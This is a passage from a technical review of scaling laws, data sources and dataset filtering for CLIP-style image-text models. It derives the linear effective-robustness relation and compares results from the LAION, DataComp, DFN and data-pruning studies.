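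The training software also supports this reading. OpenCLIP's documentation gives the warm-up in steps and the length of training in epochs. A sample ResNet-50 command in its code repository, *open clip*, has the same batch size per GPU, learning rate and weight decay as the paper, and the only number of steps in it is a warm-up of 10,000. This is still not proof, because the code Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues released in *clip quality not quantity* downloads the datasets but includes no training commands, and the dissertation repeats the phrase about 5,000 steps without explaining it.

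If 5,000 is the warm-up length, the smallest run spent about a third of its training climbing to the peak learning rate, and the largest spent about a fiftieth. According to *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, warm-up helps mainly by letting a network tolerate a higher peak. If devoting so much of their training to warm-up left short runs undertrained, error at 1 million pairs was too high and the curves fall too steeply. The curves could instead be too shallow, for instance if the peak learning rate suited short runs and held back long ones.

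Repeating the training with three seeds can't reveal either bias, because all three runs used the same settings. Comparing sources at a single size is safer because the training recipe was the same, but that recipe may still suit some sources better than others. Nguyen and colleagues describe their tuning as minimal and suggest checking whether the trends hold when hyperparameters vary.

### Deriving the line

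The same recipe is much less of a problem when measuring effective robustness, because Miller and colleagues found that neither hyperparameters nor training set size shifts the line. Nguyen and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simple classifier.

In their model, an image is a list of d numbers, x, from one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1:

x = y·θ + (‖θ‖/ρ)·z

Here θ is the direction in which the two classes differ, ‖θ‖ is its length, and z is random noise whose d entries are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Images are clearer when ρ is larger. A data source consists only of a direction θ and a clarity ρ.

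The classifier has to estimate θ from n training images. The simplest method multiplies every image by its label, so that both classes point the same way, and takes the average. Averaging n images divides the noise by √n. For training methods in general, the learned direction w is

w = θ + ξ·(‖θ‖/(ρ√n))·z′

where z′ is another list of random noise. The factor ξ is 1 for simple averaging and larger for a method that adds more noise. Hyperparameters enter the model only through ξ.

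Each test set i has its own direction θᵢ and clarity ρᵢ. The classifier multiplies a test image's d numbers by the matching entries of w and adds the products. A positive sum means class +1. If we reverse the sign of the sum for images whose true class is −1, a positive value always means a correct answer.

The sum has d random terms, so when d is large it is close to normally distributed, and the chance that it is positive is Φ(mean / standard deviation). The probit of accuracy is therefore the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is why lines appear on a probit scale.

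The mean is ‖θ‖·‖θᵢ‖·cos(θᵢ, θ). The cosine is 1 when the source and the test set separate the classes in the same direction, and 0 when the two directions are at right angles. The published proof takes the spread from noise in w multiplied by noise in the test image. Over d entries, this has a standard deviation of

ξ·‖θ‖·‖θᵢ‖·√d / (ρ·ρᵢ·√n)

Dividing the mean by this gives the central formula of the theorem:

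probit(accᵢ) = cos(θᵢ, θ)·ρᵢ·ρ·√(n/d) / ξ

For two test sets, the ratio is

probit(acc₂) / probit(acc₁) = cos(θ₂, θ)·ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ)·ρ₁)

Training set size n, training noise ξ and the clarity of the training images ρ appear in both accuracies through the same factor, so they cancel in the ratio. The line depends on the two test sets and, of the source's properties, only on its direction θ.

The "skill" model of Recht and colleagues also produces a line, but its slope and offset depend only on the test sets, so it can't explain why CLIP models trained on different sources fall on different lines. In the newer model, the line is steeper for a source whose direction is closer to the shifted test set.

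### A worked example

Suppose a model has a probit of 0.8 on the reference set and 0.4 on the shifted one. Its accuracies are 79% and 66%, and the slope of its line is 0.5. If worse hyperparameters double ξ, both probits halve, to 0.4 and 0.2, and the accuracies fall to 66% and 58%, but the slope stays at 0.5.

Losing three quarters of the training data has the same effect, because √(1/4) = 1/2. It is therefore impossible to tell from accuracy alone whether the model had too few images or bad settings. This hardly matters in a study of robustness, since both models are on the same line, but confusing the two causes in a study of data efficiency is a serious error, equivalent to miscounting the dataset by a factor of four.

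The example also shows why data efficiency depends on the test set. When the dataset grows back to its full size, error falls from 34% to 21% on the reference set and from 42% to 34% on the shifted one. The scaling exponent b is therefore 0.35 on the reference set and 0.14 on the shifted set, although the source, the model and the line are the same. Some of the variation that Nguyen and colleagues observed between test sets may therefore come from the difficulty of the test images.

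Settings that were equally bad at every dataset size would not change the growth rate. If ξ were always twice its best value, both probits would be half as large but would still grow as n^0.5. The growth rate changes when the recipe suits some dataset sizes better than others. If the recipe works better for longer runs, so that ξ falls as n^(−0.1), both probits grow as n^0.6.

With ten times the data, a reference probit of 0.2 then rises to 0.80, when it should have risen to 0.63. Accuracy goes from 58% to 79%, compared with 74% at constant ξ. A researcher would measure a growth rate of 0.6 where the data alone accounts for 0.5, and a plot of robustness would give no hint of the error because the models never leave the line. (These are growth rates of the probit, which is not the same thing as the exponent b for error.)

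Comparisons between sources can have the same error. If ξ falls with training set size for Flickr images but stays constant for Reddit images, Flickr will look more data-efficient even if the two sources are equally good. Tuning hyperparameters for each source at every size would bring ξ close to its lowest value each time and remove most of the error.

Such a search takes a lot of compute at full scale. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI needed 18 days on 592 GPUs to train one of its CLIP models on 400 million pairs. They defend their small datasets by pointing out that public models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer fall on the same line as OpenAI's. This is a good defence of their robustness results but not of their data-efficiency curves, because two models can fall on the same line even if their accuracies grow at different rates as data is added.

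### Can a less robust source overtake?

The published formula seems to rule out one source overtaking the other if ξ is the same for both. Each source's probit grows as √n, so the source that is ahead at 1 million images is still ahead at 1 billion.

The formula can't be right for very large datasets, however. As n grows without limit it predicts 100% accuracy, but even a classifier that knew θ exactly would misread some noisy test images. The published proof leaves out the noise in the test image along the direction θ. Including it gives

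probit(accᵢ) = cos(θᵢ, θ)·ρᵢ / √(1 + ξ²d/(ρ²n))

The square root is the same for every test set, so n and ξ still cancel and the line does not change. When the fraction under the root is much larger than 1, this formula is nearly the published one, and the numbers in the worked example are for that case. When n is very large, the probit approaches cos(θᵢ, θ)·ρᵢ, so each test set has its own irreducible error.

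With this correction, a less robust source can overtake a more robust one in accuracy as the training set grows. On a given test set, a source's accuracy with little data depends on the product of its cosine and its clarity ρ. With plenty of data, averaging removes the training noise, so accuracy depends only on the cosine. In an invented example, source A has clear images (ρ = 3), with cosines of 0.5 to the reference set and 0.4 to the shifted one. Source B has noisy images (ρ = 1), with cosines of 0.9 and 0.6. Both test sets have a clarity of 4, and ξ = 1. Source A's line has a slope of 0.8, against 0.67 for source B, so A gives more effective robustness.

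| n/d | A, reference | A, shifted | B, reference | B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.7% | 67.7% | 64.0% | 59.4% |
| 0.1 | 91.6% | 86.5% | 86.1% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 97.1% | 93.5% | 99.5% | 95.5% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 94.4% | over 99.9% | 98.9% |

Source B starts eight points behind A on shifted images and overtakes it at n = 0.6d, although B's models are on the lower line throughout. A developer who tested both sources only on small subsets would choose A, even though B does better with enough data. The curves from 1 to 15 million pairs are too short and too poorly tuned to show whether any of the six real sources behave like this.

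The formula also accounts for the results Nguyen and colleagues got by mixing sources. In a mixture, θ is the average of the sources' directions, weighted by the number of images from each. Equal parts of A and B, with directions of equal length, give a slope of (0.4 + 0.6)/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.71, between the two original slopes. The team proved that the slope of a mixture always lies between those of its parts. The slope doesn't depend on the mixture's total size, which fits the nearly identical lines of the smaller and larger YFCC-LAION mixtures.

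### Where the proof stops applying

The proof covers classification with two classes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy and a probit of 0. All the lines in the model pass through that point. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, guessing gives 0.1%, and nobody has derived the corresponding line. Nguyen and colleagues checked the straight lines only for models with at least 10% accuracy on ImageNet, which probably excludes some models trained on the smallest subsets. They suggest training weaker models to see whether real lines also pass through the point of random guessing.

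The classifier is linear and works on a fixed list of numbers, whereas a CLIP model learns which features to extract. The growth rate of 0.5 comes from averaging independent noise, so it doesn't predict the rate for deep networks. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent across entries. Miller and colleagues had already shown that a shift that changes the pattern of the noise can break the linear trend, and Nguyen and colleagues list this as a case their theory doesn't yet cover.

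For tuning, the most important assumption is that training is unbiased, meaning that w equals θ on average. Hyperparameters can then make the learned direction noisier but can't turn it systematically. In practice, they may well turn it and so alter the cosines, for example if strong colour changes to the training images make a network rely more on shape. If the cosine with the shifted set rose from 0.4 to 0.5 while the cosine with the reference set stayed the same, the slope would rise by a quarter, and tuning would have changed effective robustness as well as accuracy.

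## 2022 to 2025: comparing data sources at web scale

Nguyen and colleagues trained on at most 15 million image-text pairs from any one source, whereas OpenAI had used 400 million. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on up to 2.3 billion pairs from LAION, fitted power laws to the results, and compared them with OpenAI's models.

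### Twenty-nine training runs

LAION's makers collected images and captions from Common Crawl and kept the pairs that one of OpenAI's CLIP models rated as good matches. Cherti and colleagues trained models on 80 million, about 400 million and 2.3 billion of these pairs. The two larger sets came from separate rounds of collection, so the team checked that they were comparable. A network trained on 400 million randomly chosen pairs from the largest set scored 63.6% on ImageNet, and the same network trained on the existing 400-million set scored 63.4%.

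The image networks are vision transformers with names such as B/32. The letter gives the size, rising from B through L, H and g to G, and the number gives the width of each image patch in pixels. Smaller patches require more computation per image. The team trained B/32, B/16 and L/14 on every combination of the three datasets and three training lengths (3, 13 and 34 billion samples seen). Their budget allowed only one run each for H/14 and g/14. The 29 runs took more than a million GPU-hours.

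The horizontal axis of their curves is compute, C, the number of operations per sample multiplied by the number of samples seen. They divided this axis into bins, kept the best model in each bin, and fitted a power law without a floor. They did the same for three of OpenAI's models. The table gives the slopes on log-log axes and the share of errors that ten times the compute would remove.

| Test | LAION, slope | LAION, errors removed | OpenAI, slope | OpenAI, errors removed |
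|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.11 | 22% | −0.16 | 31% |
| Five shifted sets, average | −0.13 | 26% | −0.24 | 42% |
| COCO retrieval | −0.08 | 17% | −0.05 | 11% |
| Flickr30K retrieval | −0.19 | 35% | −0.10 | 21% |

In the retrieval tests, the model receives a caption and must find the matching photograph among 5,000 in COCO or 1,000 in Flickr30K. An error means the matching photograph is not among the model's first five choices.

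OpenAI's models improve faster on classification, and LAION's improve faster on retrieval. Cherti and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data, because both sets of models used the same networks and nearly the same training recipes. OpenAI's dataset, WIT-400M, is unrelated to WIT, the Wikipedia dataset in the comparison of six sources.

Cherti and colleagues print the full equations in the 2023 conference version, but the rounded exponents make them of little use for forecasting. When C is around 10¹², changing the exponent by 0.005 changes the predicted error by about 15%. For OpenAI's L/14, the printed equation 23.18·C^(−0.16) predicts an error of 27.4%, while the measured error is 24.5%.

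### Three models behind OpenAI's slopes

OpenAI's slopes come from only three vision transformers, B/32, B/16 and L/14. Each was trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs and processed about 13 billion samples. Only the network changes, so the slopes show the benefit of larger networks and smaller patches, not of collecting more images. LAION's slopes come from runs in which the networks, datasets and training lengths all vary.

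Cherti and colleagues also trained these three networks on 400 million LAION pairs for 13 billion samples, matching the number of images and samples OpenAI used. OpenAI's lead on ImageNet was 0.4 percentage points for B/32, 1.3 for B/16 and 2.8 for L/14. Between the smallest and the largest network, the slope is −0.16 for OpenAI and −0.12 for LAION, so matching the training narrows the gap between the slopes only slightly. OpenAI's older ResNets also improve faster on classification and more slowly on retrieval, so the pattern is not limited to vision transformers.

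Neither LAION's data nor OpenAI's is better overall. With the same L/14 network and the same amount of training, the network trained on LAION identifies the car model correctly in 89.5% of images, compared with 77.8% for OpenAI's. On photographed house numbers, OpenAI's network is more accurate, at 58.5% compared with 49.5%. A developer who looked only at ImageNet results would miss both differences.

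The steep scaling slope of OpenAI's models on shifted images is probably due in large part to ImageNet-A. Cherti and colleagues give separate scores for four of the shifted test sets after fine-tuning on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, OpenAI's model and the LAION model trained for 34 billion samples score almost the same with the small B/32 network, but OpenAI's model leads by 12 points with L/14. Its L/14 lead is about one point or less on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, and it is two points behind on sketches. An average over several test sets can therefore hide that one set accounts for most of the difference.

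### New images or more passes?

Compute can grow in three ways:

C = k · D · p

Here k is the number of operations per sample, D is the number of distinct images and p is the number of passes through them. The product D·p is the number of samples seen. A developer can increase compute C tenfold by using a larger network or more passes, without collecting new images. An exponent for compute therefore can't be used to predict the effect of having ten times as many images.

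The full grid of runs can isolate the effect of the number of distinct images, because it includes runs that differ in that number but use the same network and number of samples. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Samples seen | 80 million images | 400 million | 2.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 3 billion | 51.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| B/32 | 13 billion | 56.5% | 63.2% | 62.5% |
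| B/32 | 34 billion | 56.4% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| L/14 | 3 billion | 61.1% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| L/14 | 13 billion | 64.0% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| L/14 | 34 billion | 64.8% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

Increasing the dataset from 80 million to 400 million images helps in every row. A further increase to 2.3 billion makes little difference until the models see 34 billion samples. Cherti and colleagues call this a bottleneck because, in a short training run, the number of samples seen limits accuracy and additional images can't help much. Comparing the two larger datasets only at 13 billion samples would therefore have missed the benefit of the 2.3 billion images.

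The images probably did not cause B/32's drop in accuracy from 63.2% to 62.5%. The two runs used different batch sizes, and a control run showed that this alone can change accuracy by about half a point.

With few images, dataset size becomes the bottleneck instead. On 80 million images, raising the number of samples seen from 13 billion to 34 billion adds less than a point for L/14 and nothing for B/32. The longest runs went through this dataset about 425 times without a noticeable drop in ImageNet accuracy. Repetition seems to harm CLIP training less than it harms the label-based training of Zhai and colleagues.

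For L/14 at 34 billion samples, the exponent b for distinct images is 0.18 over the first step and 0.03 over the second. In the second step, increasing the number of images nearly sixfold reduced errors by only 5%. The curve for Zhai and colleagues' 303-million-parameter network flattened similarly. The LAION comparison keeps the network and the training length fixed, so the flattening doesn't mean that the source had run out of useful images. A larger network trained for longer might gain more from the same 2.3 billion images.

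Fang and colleagues had ruled out dataset size as the cause of CLIP's robustness by citing experiments on much smaller datasets. The LAION grid allows a comparison at web scale. One B/32 network was trained for 425 passes over 80 million images and scored 56.4% on ImageNet and an average of 43.0% on the five shifted sets. Another was trained on 2.3 billion images for little more than one pass and scored 57.4% and 42.4%. The corresponding B/16 networks scored 61.3% and 49.3% with 80 million images, and 61.8% and 48.1% with 2.3 billion. At similar ImageNet accuracy, 29 times as many images from the same source gave no advantage on shifted images. These are only two pairs, and the networks also differ in training length, but the results agree with what Taori, Miller and their colleagues found on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

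### How the forecasts turned out

Cherti and colleagues used their ImageNet curve to forecast the accuracy of models they had not yet trained. They predicted that g/14 would score 79.1% if trained on 2.3 billion pairs for 34 billion samples. The version LAION later released was trained for 34.5 billion samples and scored 78.4%.

The curve overestimated g/14's accuracy by 0.7 points, a large error for such a small extrapolation. H/14, the best model in the study, had reached 78.0%, and g/14 needed only about 1.5 times its compute. The curve predicted a gain of 1.1 points, but the actual gain was 0.4.

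The forecast for the still larger G/14 was 80.5%. Wortsman (2023), in *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP*, reports 80.1% for the finished model, but it was not trained the way the forecast assumed. To save computation, the team left out half of each image's patches during the first 32 billion samples, which gave 79.1%. They then trained three versions further on complete images. The best scored 79.45%, and averaging the weights of all three gave 80.1%.

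Leaving out patches cuts compute by nearly half, so the first result should fall between the forecasts for 13 billion samples (78.3%) and 34 billion samples (80.5%), and at 79.1% it does. The final result of 80.1% is less informative because the original runs did not use weight averaging.

Both models performed worse than forecast, as would be expected if the forecasts left out a floor on error. Repeated data could have the same effect, since training on 34 billion samples takes about 15 passes through the largest dataset.

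### A denser grid

In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the 2022 study, set out to remove both problems. They trained 15 network configurations (five sizes with three patch widths each) for 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to 3 billion samples. Each dataset had about 1.4 billion pairs, so no run went through its data much more than twice. They also searched for the best batch size, learning rate and warm-up for each run, so their curves are closer than the 2022 curves to what well-tuned models can achieve.

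They compared CLIP with MaMMUT, a model that learns to write captions as well as to match them with images. For each amount of compute they took the lowest error and fitted the same doubly saturating law that Zhai and colleagues had used. For CLIP trained on DataComp, a public dataset of filtered web images, the result on ImageNet is

E = 57.9·(C + 9.7×10⁷)^(−0.227) + 0.111

where C is in billions of operations. (The paper lists the constant added to C as 18.391, which only makes sense as a natural logarithm. With 9.7×10⁷, the error at zero compute comes out at about 100%, as it should for guessing among 1,000 classes.)

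The DataComp exponent of 0.227 is twice the 0.11 found for LAION in 2022, but the two curves are about equally steep where they overlap. The newer formula includes an error floor of 0.111, which flattens the curve. At an error of 22%, its slope is −0.227 × (1 − 0.111/0.22), or −0.11. Most of the difference between the exponents therefore comes from the floor rather than from faster improvement in DataComp models.

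For this reason, Nezhurina and colleagues warn against ranking models by their exponents, and instead compare the slopes of the fitted curves at chosen amounts of compute. The constants are also unstable. When the team used a constant learning rate, MaMMUT's exponent rose from 0.233 to 0.379 and its floor from 7.6% to 19.8%. The higher floor can't be MaMMUT's true limit, because the team later trained a MaMMUT model with an error of 19.7%.

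To test the formula, the researchers fitted it only to runs below a certain amount of compute and used it to predict the results of the larger ones. The table shows four held-out models, each trained for 3 billion samples.

| Model | Measured accuracy | Predicted, with floor | Predicted, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 76.6% | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| CLIP H/14 | 78.4% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 78.4% | 77.7% | 79.4% |
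| MaMMUT H/14 | 79.4% | 80.1% | 82.4% |

The law with a floor is off by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Without the floor, every prediction is too high, by two to three points for the largest networks. This supports the idea that the missing floor made the 2022 forecasts too optimistic. The test is modest, though, because the largest held-out model used less than three times the compute of the cut-off.

The dense measurements also showed that CLIP has the lower error with little compute, but MaMMUT overtakes it somewhere between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ billion operations. The crossing appeared in the same range on all three datasets the team used. A comparison at one small scale would have favored CLIP and missed MaMMUT's advantage at larger scales.

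### DataComp, Re-LAION and DFN

The three datasets are nearly the same size, so differences between their curves should come from their contents. Re-LAION is a version of LAION with additional safety filtering, and DFN is a collection filtered by a specially trained network. Both originally had about 2 billion pairs, but about 30% of the web links had stopped working by the time Nezhurina and colleagues downloaded the images.

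On ImageNet, models trained on DataComp improved faster with compute than models trained on Re-LAION. On COCO retrieval, Re-LAION had a slight advantage. DFN was better than either on both tasks. The rankings were the same for CLIP and MaMMUT, so they are less likely to be a quirk of one training method.

The comparison with DFN covers a smaller range, up to L/14 and 300 million samples. L/14 models trained by other groups provide a check at a much larger scale. The table shows the scores that Nezhurina and colleagues report for L/14 CLIP models.

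| Training data | Samples seen | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 13 billion | 75.5% | 69.8% | 60.0% |
| LAION, 2.3 billion | 34 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| DataComp, 1.4 billion | 13 billion | 79.2% | 72.1% | 69.9% |
| DFN, 2 billion | 13 billion | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

The datasets keep the same ranking when training grows from 300 million samples to about 40 times as many. DataComp's advantage over LAION on ImageNet is especially clear because the DataComp model trained on fewer distinct images and processed less than half as many samples.

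DFN's lead is harder to interpret because its filtering network was fine-tuned on ImageNet and COCO, the same two collections the comparison uses for testing. The filter may have favoured images that resemble those in the tests, so a lead on tasks unrelated to either collection would be better evidence that DFN is the best general source.

Nguyen and colleagues had found that all six of their sources gave the same line on ImageNet-V2. In this table, however, the OpenAI and LAION models are only 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but 2.1 apart on ImageNet-V2. The results don't conflict, because OpenAI's source was not among the six, but sources can evidently differ even on the mildest shift.

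### The robustness curve

Nezhurina and colleagues also fitted curves to error on ImageNet-V2 and to average error on the five shifted sets. Both fell steadily with compute, and MaMMUT again overtook CLIP at larger scales. They describe MaMMUT's robustness as scaling better than CLIP's.

In Taori and colleagues' terms, however, these curves show absolute accuracy on shifted images. MaMMUT also does better on ordinary ImageNet images, so it could be further up the same line as CLIP. The finished L/14 models suggest it mostly is. MaMMUT scores 80.3% on ImageNet and 73.8% on ImageNet-V2, 1.2 and 1.7 points above the CLIP model trained on DataComp. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted has a slope of 1.11, so a 1.2-point gain on ImageNet predicts a 1.3-point gain on ImageNet-V2. On a test set of 10,000 images, the remaining 0.4 points are too few to count as evidence that MaMMUT is above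 CLIP's line.

The published robustness curves cover only DataComp, so the study doesn't show whether DFN or Re-LAION would give higher effective robustness at the same ImageNet accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues had made that comparison for smaller datasets.

### Two forecasts and the effect of repetition

Nezhurina and colleagues used the DataComp curves to predict the accuracy of two L/14 models trained for 12.8 billion samples, about four times the longest training length in their fits.

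| Model | Forecast | 95% interval | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 79.6% | 78.8% to 80.4% | 79.2% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 82.0% | 81.5% to 82.6% | 80.3% |

The CLIP result, from the team that built DataComp, falls within the forecast's interval, while the MaMMUT result is well below it. Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that repeated data is the cause. Their forecast assumes that nearly all samples are new, but drawing 12.8 billion samples from 1.4 billion pairs takes about nine passes through the data.

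Repetition probably plays some part, but it doesn't fully explain MaMMUT's miss. The CLIP model also made nine passes through the same dataset but missed its forecast by only 0.4 points. To account for the whole miss, repetition would have to harm MaMMUT about four times as much as CLIP.

A second set of curves from the same study suggests another cause of the miss. The team replaced compute with the number of samples seen and took the lowest error that any network reached at each training length. For the compute of the finished MaMMUT model, this law predicts 79.9%, with an interval from 79.5% to 80.4% that includes the measured 80.3%. Both laws are based on the same experiments and assume the same fresh data, but their forecasts differ by two points. At least part of the miss may therefore be ordinary extrapolation error, and the true uncertainty is larger than either interval suggests.

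### What a curve in samples seen measures

Nezhurina and colleagues compare the data efficiency of MaMMUT and CLIP by how performance scales with the number of samples seen, and find that MaMMUT needs fewer samples once training is long enough. Most of their runs are shorter than one pass through the data, so almost every sample is a new image, and the number of samples seen is practically the same as the training set size.

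This makes the curve a scaling law for training set size only for developers who use each image once. Someone with 10 million images would normally repeat them many times. In the LAION grid, L/14 trained on a fixed set of 80 million images gained nearly four points when training grew from 3 to 34 billion samples seen. A single-pass curve leaves out such gains from extra compute, so it overestimates both the error for small datasets and the value of new images.

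The three quantities lead to different conclusions, and each study measured only some of them:

- Both studies fitted curves for compute. These help a developer with a fixed hardware budget and plenty of images.
- Only Nezhurina and colleagues fitted a curve for samples seen. It shows how long to train when new images are available throughout.
- Only Cherti and colleagues changed the number of distinct images while holding samples seen constant. They did so at three sizes, for one source, and did not fit a law to the results.

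Comparing DataComp, Re-LAION and DFN at equal compute shows which dataset produces the best model, but not which would improve models most if it were ten times larger, because each dataset's size was fixed.

The difference between samples seen and distinct images matters more as compute budgets grow. For the compute used to train a CLIP L/14 on 12.8 billion samples, the optimal choice under the fitted law is a smaller network trained on 23 billion samples. No public dataset in the study has close to that many distinct images, and training on DataComp would use each image about 16 times.

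Language models have the same problem. The classical scaling laws assume a single pass over fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adds a term for the value of repeated or paraphrased text relative to new text, which falls as models grow. According to the fitted law, the common rule of thumb allowing four passes holds only for medium-sized models of about 3 billion parameters, and larger models should repeat data less. The L/14 results on LAION are compatible with larger image models also needing more distinct data, but a law fitted to text can't establish the right number of passes for images.

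### Comparisons from 2026

*DataComp-VLM* (Farina et al., 2026) extended controlled comparisons of training data to models that take in images and answer in text. The benchmark includes 160 datasets of four types: captioned images, documents that mix text and images, plain text, and instructions paired with answers. Participants can test ways of filtering and mixing this data by training models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 6.25 to 200 billion tokens (the small units into which models divide text and images).

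In the newer benchmark, choosing a good mixture improved the models more than filtering did. Its mixtures combine different types of data, and a model that has to follow instructions needs examples of them. The result is about general performance and doesn't show that mixing image sources raises effective robustness. It is therefore consistent with the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that mixing two sources of captioned images gave robustness between the two.

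*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested 32 of the LAION models on questions about spatial relations, counting, negation and time. ImageNet error falls steadily with scale, but the paper finds that no feasible amount of compute would bring these skills near the human level, whether it is used for more images or larger networks. It attributes this to reporting bias, people's tendency to leave obvious things out of captions. For example, few people who post a photograph of a cat on a sofa write that the cat is above the cushions.

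Counting fits this explanation, because captions mention numbers more often than the other three, and the models do relatively well on it. But the flat curves are not proof that scale is useless for these skills in general, because all 32 models learned from LAION captions. Captions that mention positions and negations could produce a steeper curve.

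## 2022 to 2026: why the same number of images can be worth more or less

DataComp, Re-LAION and DFN contain nearly the same number of image-text pairs, but models trained on DFN make fewer errors. One possible reason is that DFN's makers selected more useful pairs. Other possible reasons are differences in how often a model has to repeat its training images, how many of those images show rare things, and how closely they resemble the test images.

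### Throwing out redundant images

Under a power law, most new images improve accuracy very little. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that many of these images are redundant, so discarding the right ones could reduce error faster than a power law predicts.

In a problem simple enough to analyse mathematically, a linear classifier with N weights, called the teacher, labels random inputs. A second classifier, the student, learns from P of these examples. If the examples are a random sample, the student's test error falls in proportion to N/P, which is a power law with exponent b = 1. Later examples add less because most of them lie far from the boundary between the two classes, where the student is already right.

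Suppose we rank the examples by their distance from the boundary and keep only the closest fraction f, the hardest ones. If f stays the same as the pool grows, the error drops quickly at first but then returns to a power law with the same exponent. If f shrinks as the pool grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Each halving of the error then takes at most about as many additional examples as the previous halving, whereas under the power law it takes twice as many.

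Keeping the hardest examples hurts accuracy when the pool is small. The student model then does better with the easiest ones, which show roughly where the decision boundary is. When Sorscher and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the better choice changed with pool size in the same way.

In practice nobody knows the true boundary, so a quickly trained probe model has to estimate it. If the probe's boundary is 10° off, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool no longer helps, and at 20° the limit is 46%. Beyond that point the power law returns.

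The team tested the theory with ResNets on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and photographs of house numbers. On all three, error fell faster than a power law when they heavily pruned large pools of images. Pruning worked especially well for fine-tuning. A vision transformer pre-trained on all of ImageNet and fine-tuned on only 10% of CIFAR-10 was as accurate as one fine-tuned on the whole dataset.

Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of scoring difficulty on ImageNet, and even with the best one they could drop only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. With the exponent of 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured, dropping 20% at random would raise the error by about 7%, so good pruning avoids a fairly small loss. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores generally fails once 30% or less of the data remains. This is a serious problem for the exponential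 law, which requires the kept fraction to go on shrinking.

Dataset size in the exponential law also includes only the images kept. Keeping an ever smaller fraction means collecting a pool that grows much faster than the final dataset, so pruning mainly saves training time. It can also save labelling costs if the score doesn't need labels. For one such score, the team grouped images by their features in a network trained without labels and treated those far from the centre of their group as hard. This score worked about as well as the best label-based one as long as at least 70% to 80% of the data was kept.

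### Filtering web data

In web data, however, an image-caption pair can look hard only because its caption is wrong. Web filters therefore tend to work like LAION's, keeping pairs that a CLIP model scores as good matches.

In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark to compare such filters. They collected CommonPool, a pool of 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl, and fixed the network, the training recipe and the number of samples seen, so participants choose only which pairs to keep. The team's best filter produced DataComp-1B, the dataset called DataComp in the previous comparisons.

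Fang, Jose and colleagues later built DFN from the same pool (*Data Filtering Networks*, 2023). The table compares the resulting datasets using CLIP L/14 models that each processed 12.8 billion samples.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Shifted sets, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| LAION's rule | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.7% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.5% |
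| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 67.9% |
| DFN | about 2 billion | 81.4% | 68.8% |

The unfiltered pool gives the worst model, even though it has the most distinct images and the model sees each only once. Training on DataComp-1B, a filtered subset of the pool, reduces ImageNet error by a quarter compared with the full pool, although the model sees each image several times. The subset's smaller size doesn't explain the improvement, since smaller random subsets of the pool never did better than larger ones.

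The best filter also depends on the amount of training. With 12.8 million samples seen, keeping the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score gave 5.1% accuracy on ImageNet, while the filter behind DataComp-1B gave 3.9%. The DataComp-1B filter kept 1.4 million pairs, compared with 3.8 million for the CLIP score filter.

DataComp-1B includes an image-text pair only if it is in the top 30% by CLIP score and its image falls into one of the groups of similar images that contain ImageNet training images. Some of the gain on ImageNet may therefore come from choosing images that look like ImageNet's. Results with a pool of 1.28 billion pairs suggest that this does happen. Selecting images that resemble ImageNet's gave higher accuracy on ImageNet than selecting captions that contain ImageNet class names (57.2% versus 56.1%), but lower accuracy on the shifted sets (45.4% versus 46.5%).

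Fang and colleagues found that a good classifier isn't necessarily a good filter. A CLIP model with ImageNet accuracy about 30% below that of OpenAI's models could filter just as well. The quality of the filter's own training data mattered more. When the team replaced even a small part of a clean 10-million-pair training set with raw web data, the filter became barely better than no filter, although its ImageNet accuracy declined only gradually.

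Their best filter was a CLIP model trained on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then fine-tuned on ImageNet and two captioned photo collections. It kept the top 15% of CommonPool. It also selected 5 billion pairs from a larger pool of 42 billion, and an H/14 network trained on those reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

The team also built a dataset with a version of the filter that had not been fine-tuned, and trained a B/16 network on each dataset. Fine-tuning the filter raised accuracy from 72.9% to 76.2% on ImageNet and from 59.9% to 62.3% on the shifted sets, but slightly lowered the average across all 38 tasks in the benchmark, from 61.2% to 60.9%. DFN's lead on ImageNet therefore overstates how much better its images are in general. The filter is still useful without fine-tuning, because its dataset scored 61.2% on the 38 tasks, against 59.6% for one that combined pairs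 selected by OpenAI's CLIP with the 357 million verified pairs.

### Repeated images lose value

A strict filter leaves fewer images, so a long training run has to repeat them more often. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, wrote a scaling law in which the exponent shrinks with each pass:

bⱼ = b·(1/2)^((j−1)/τ)

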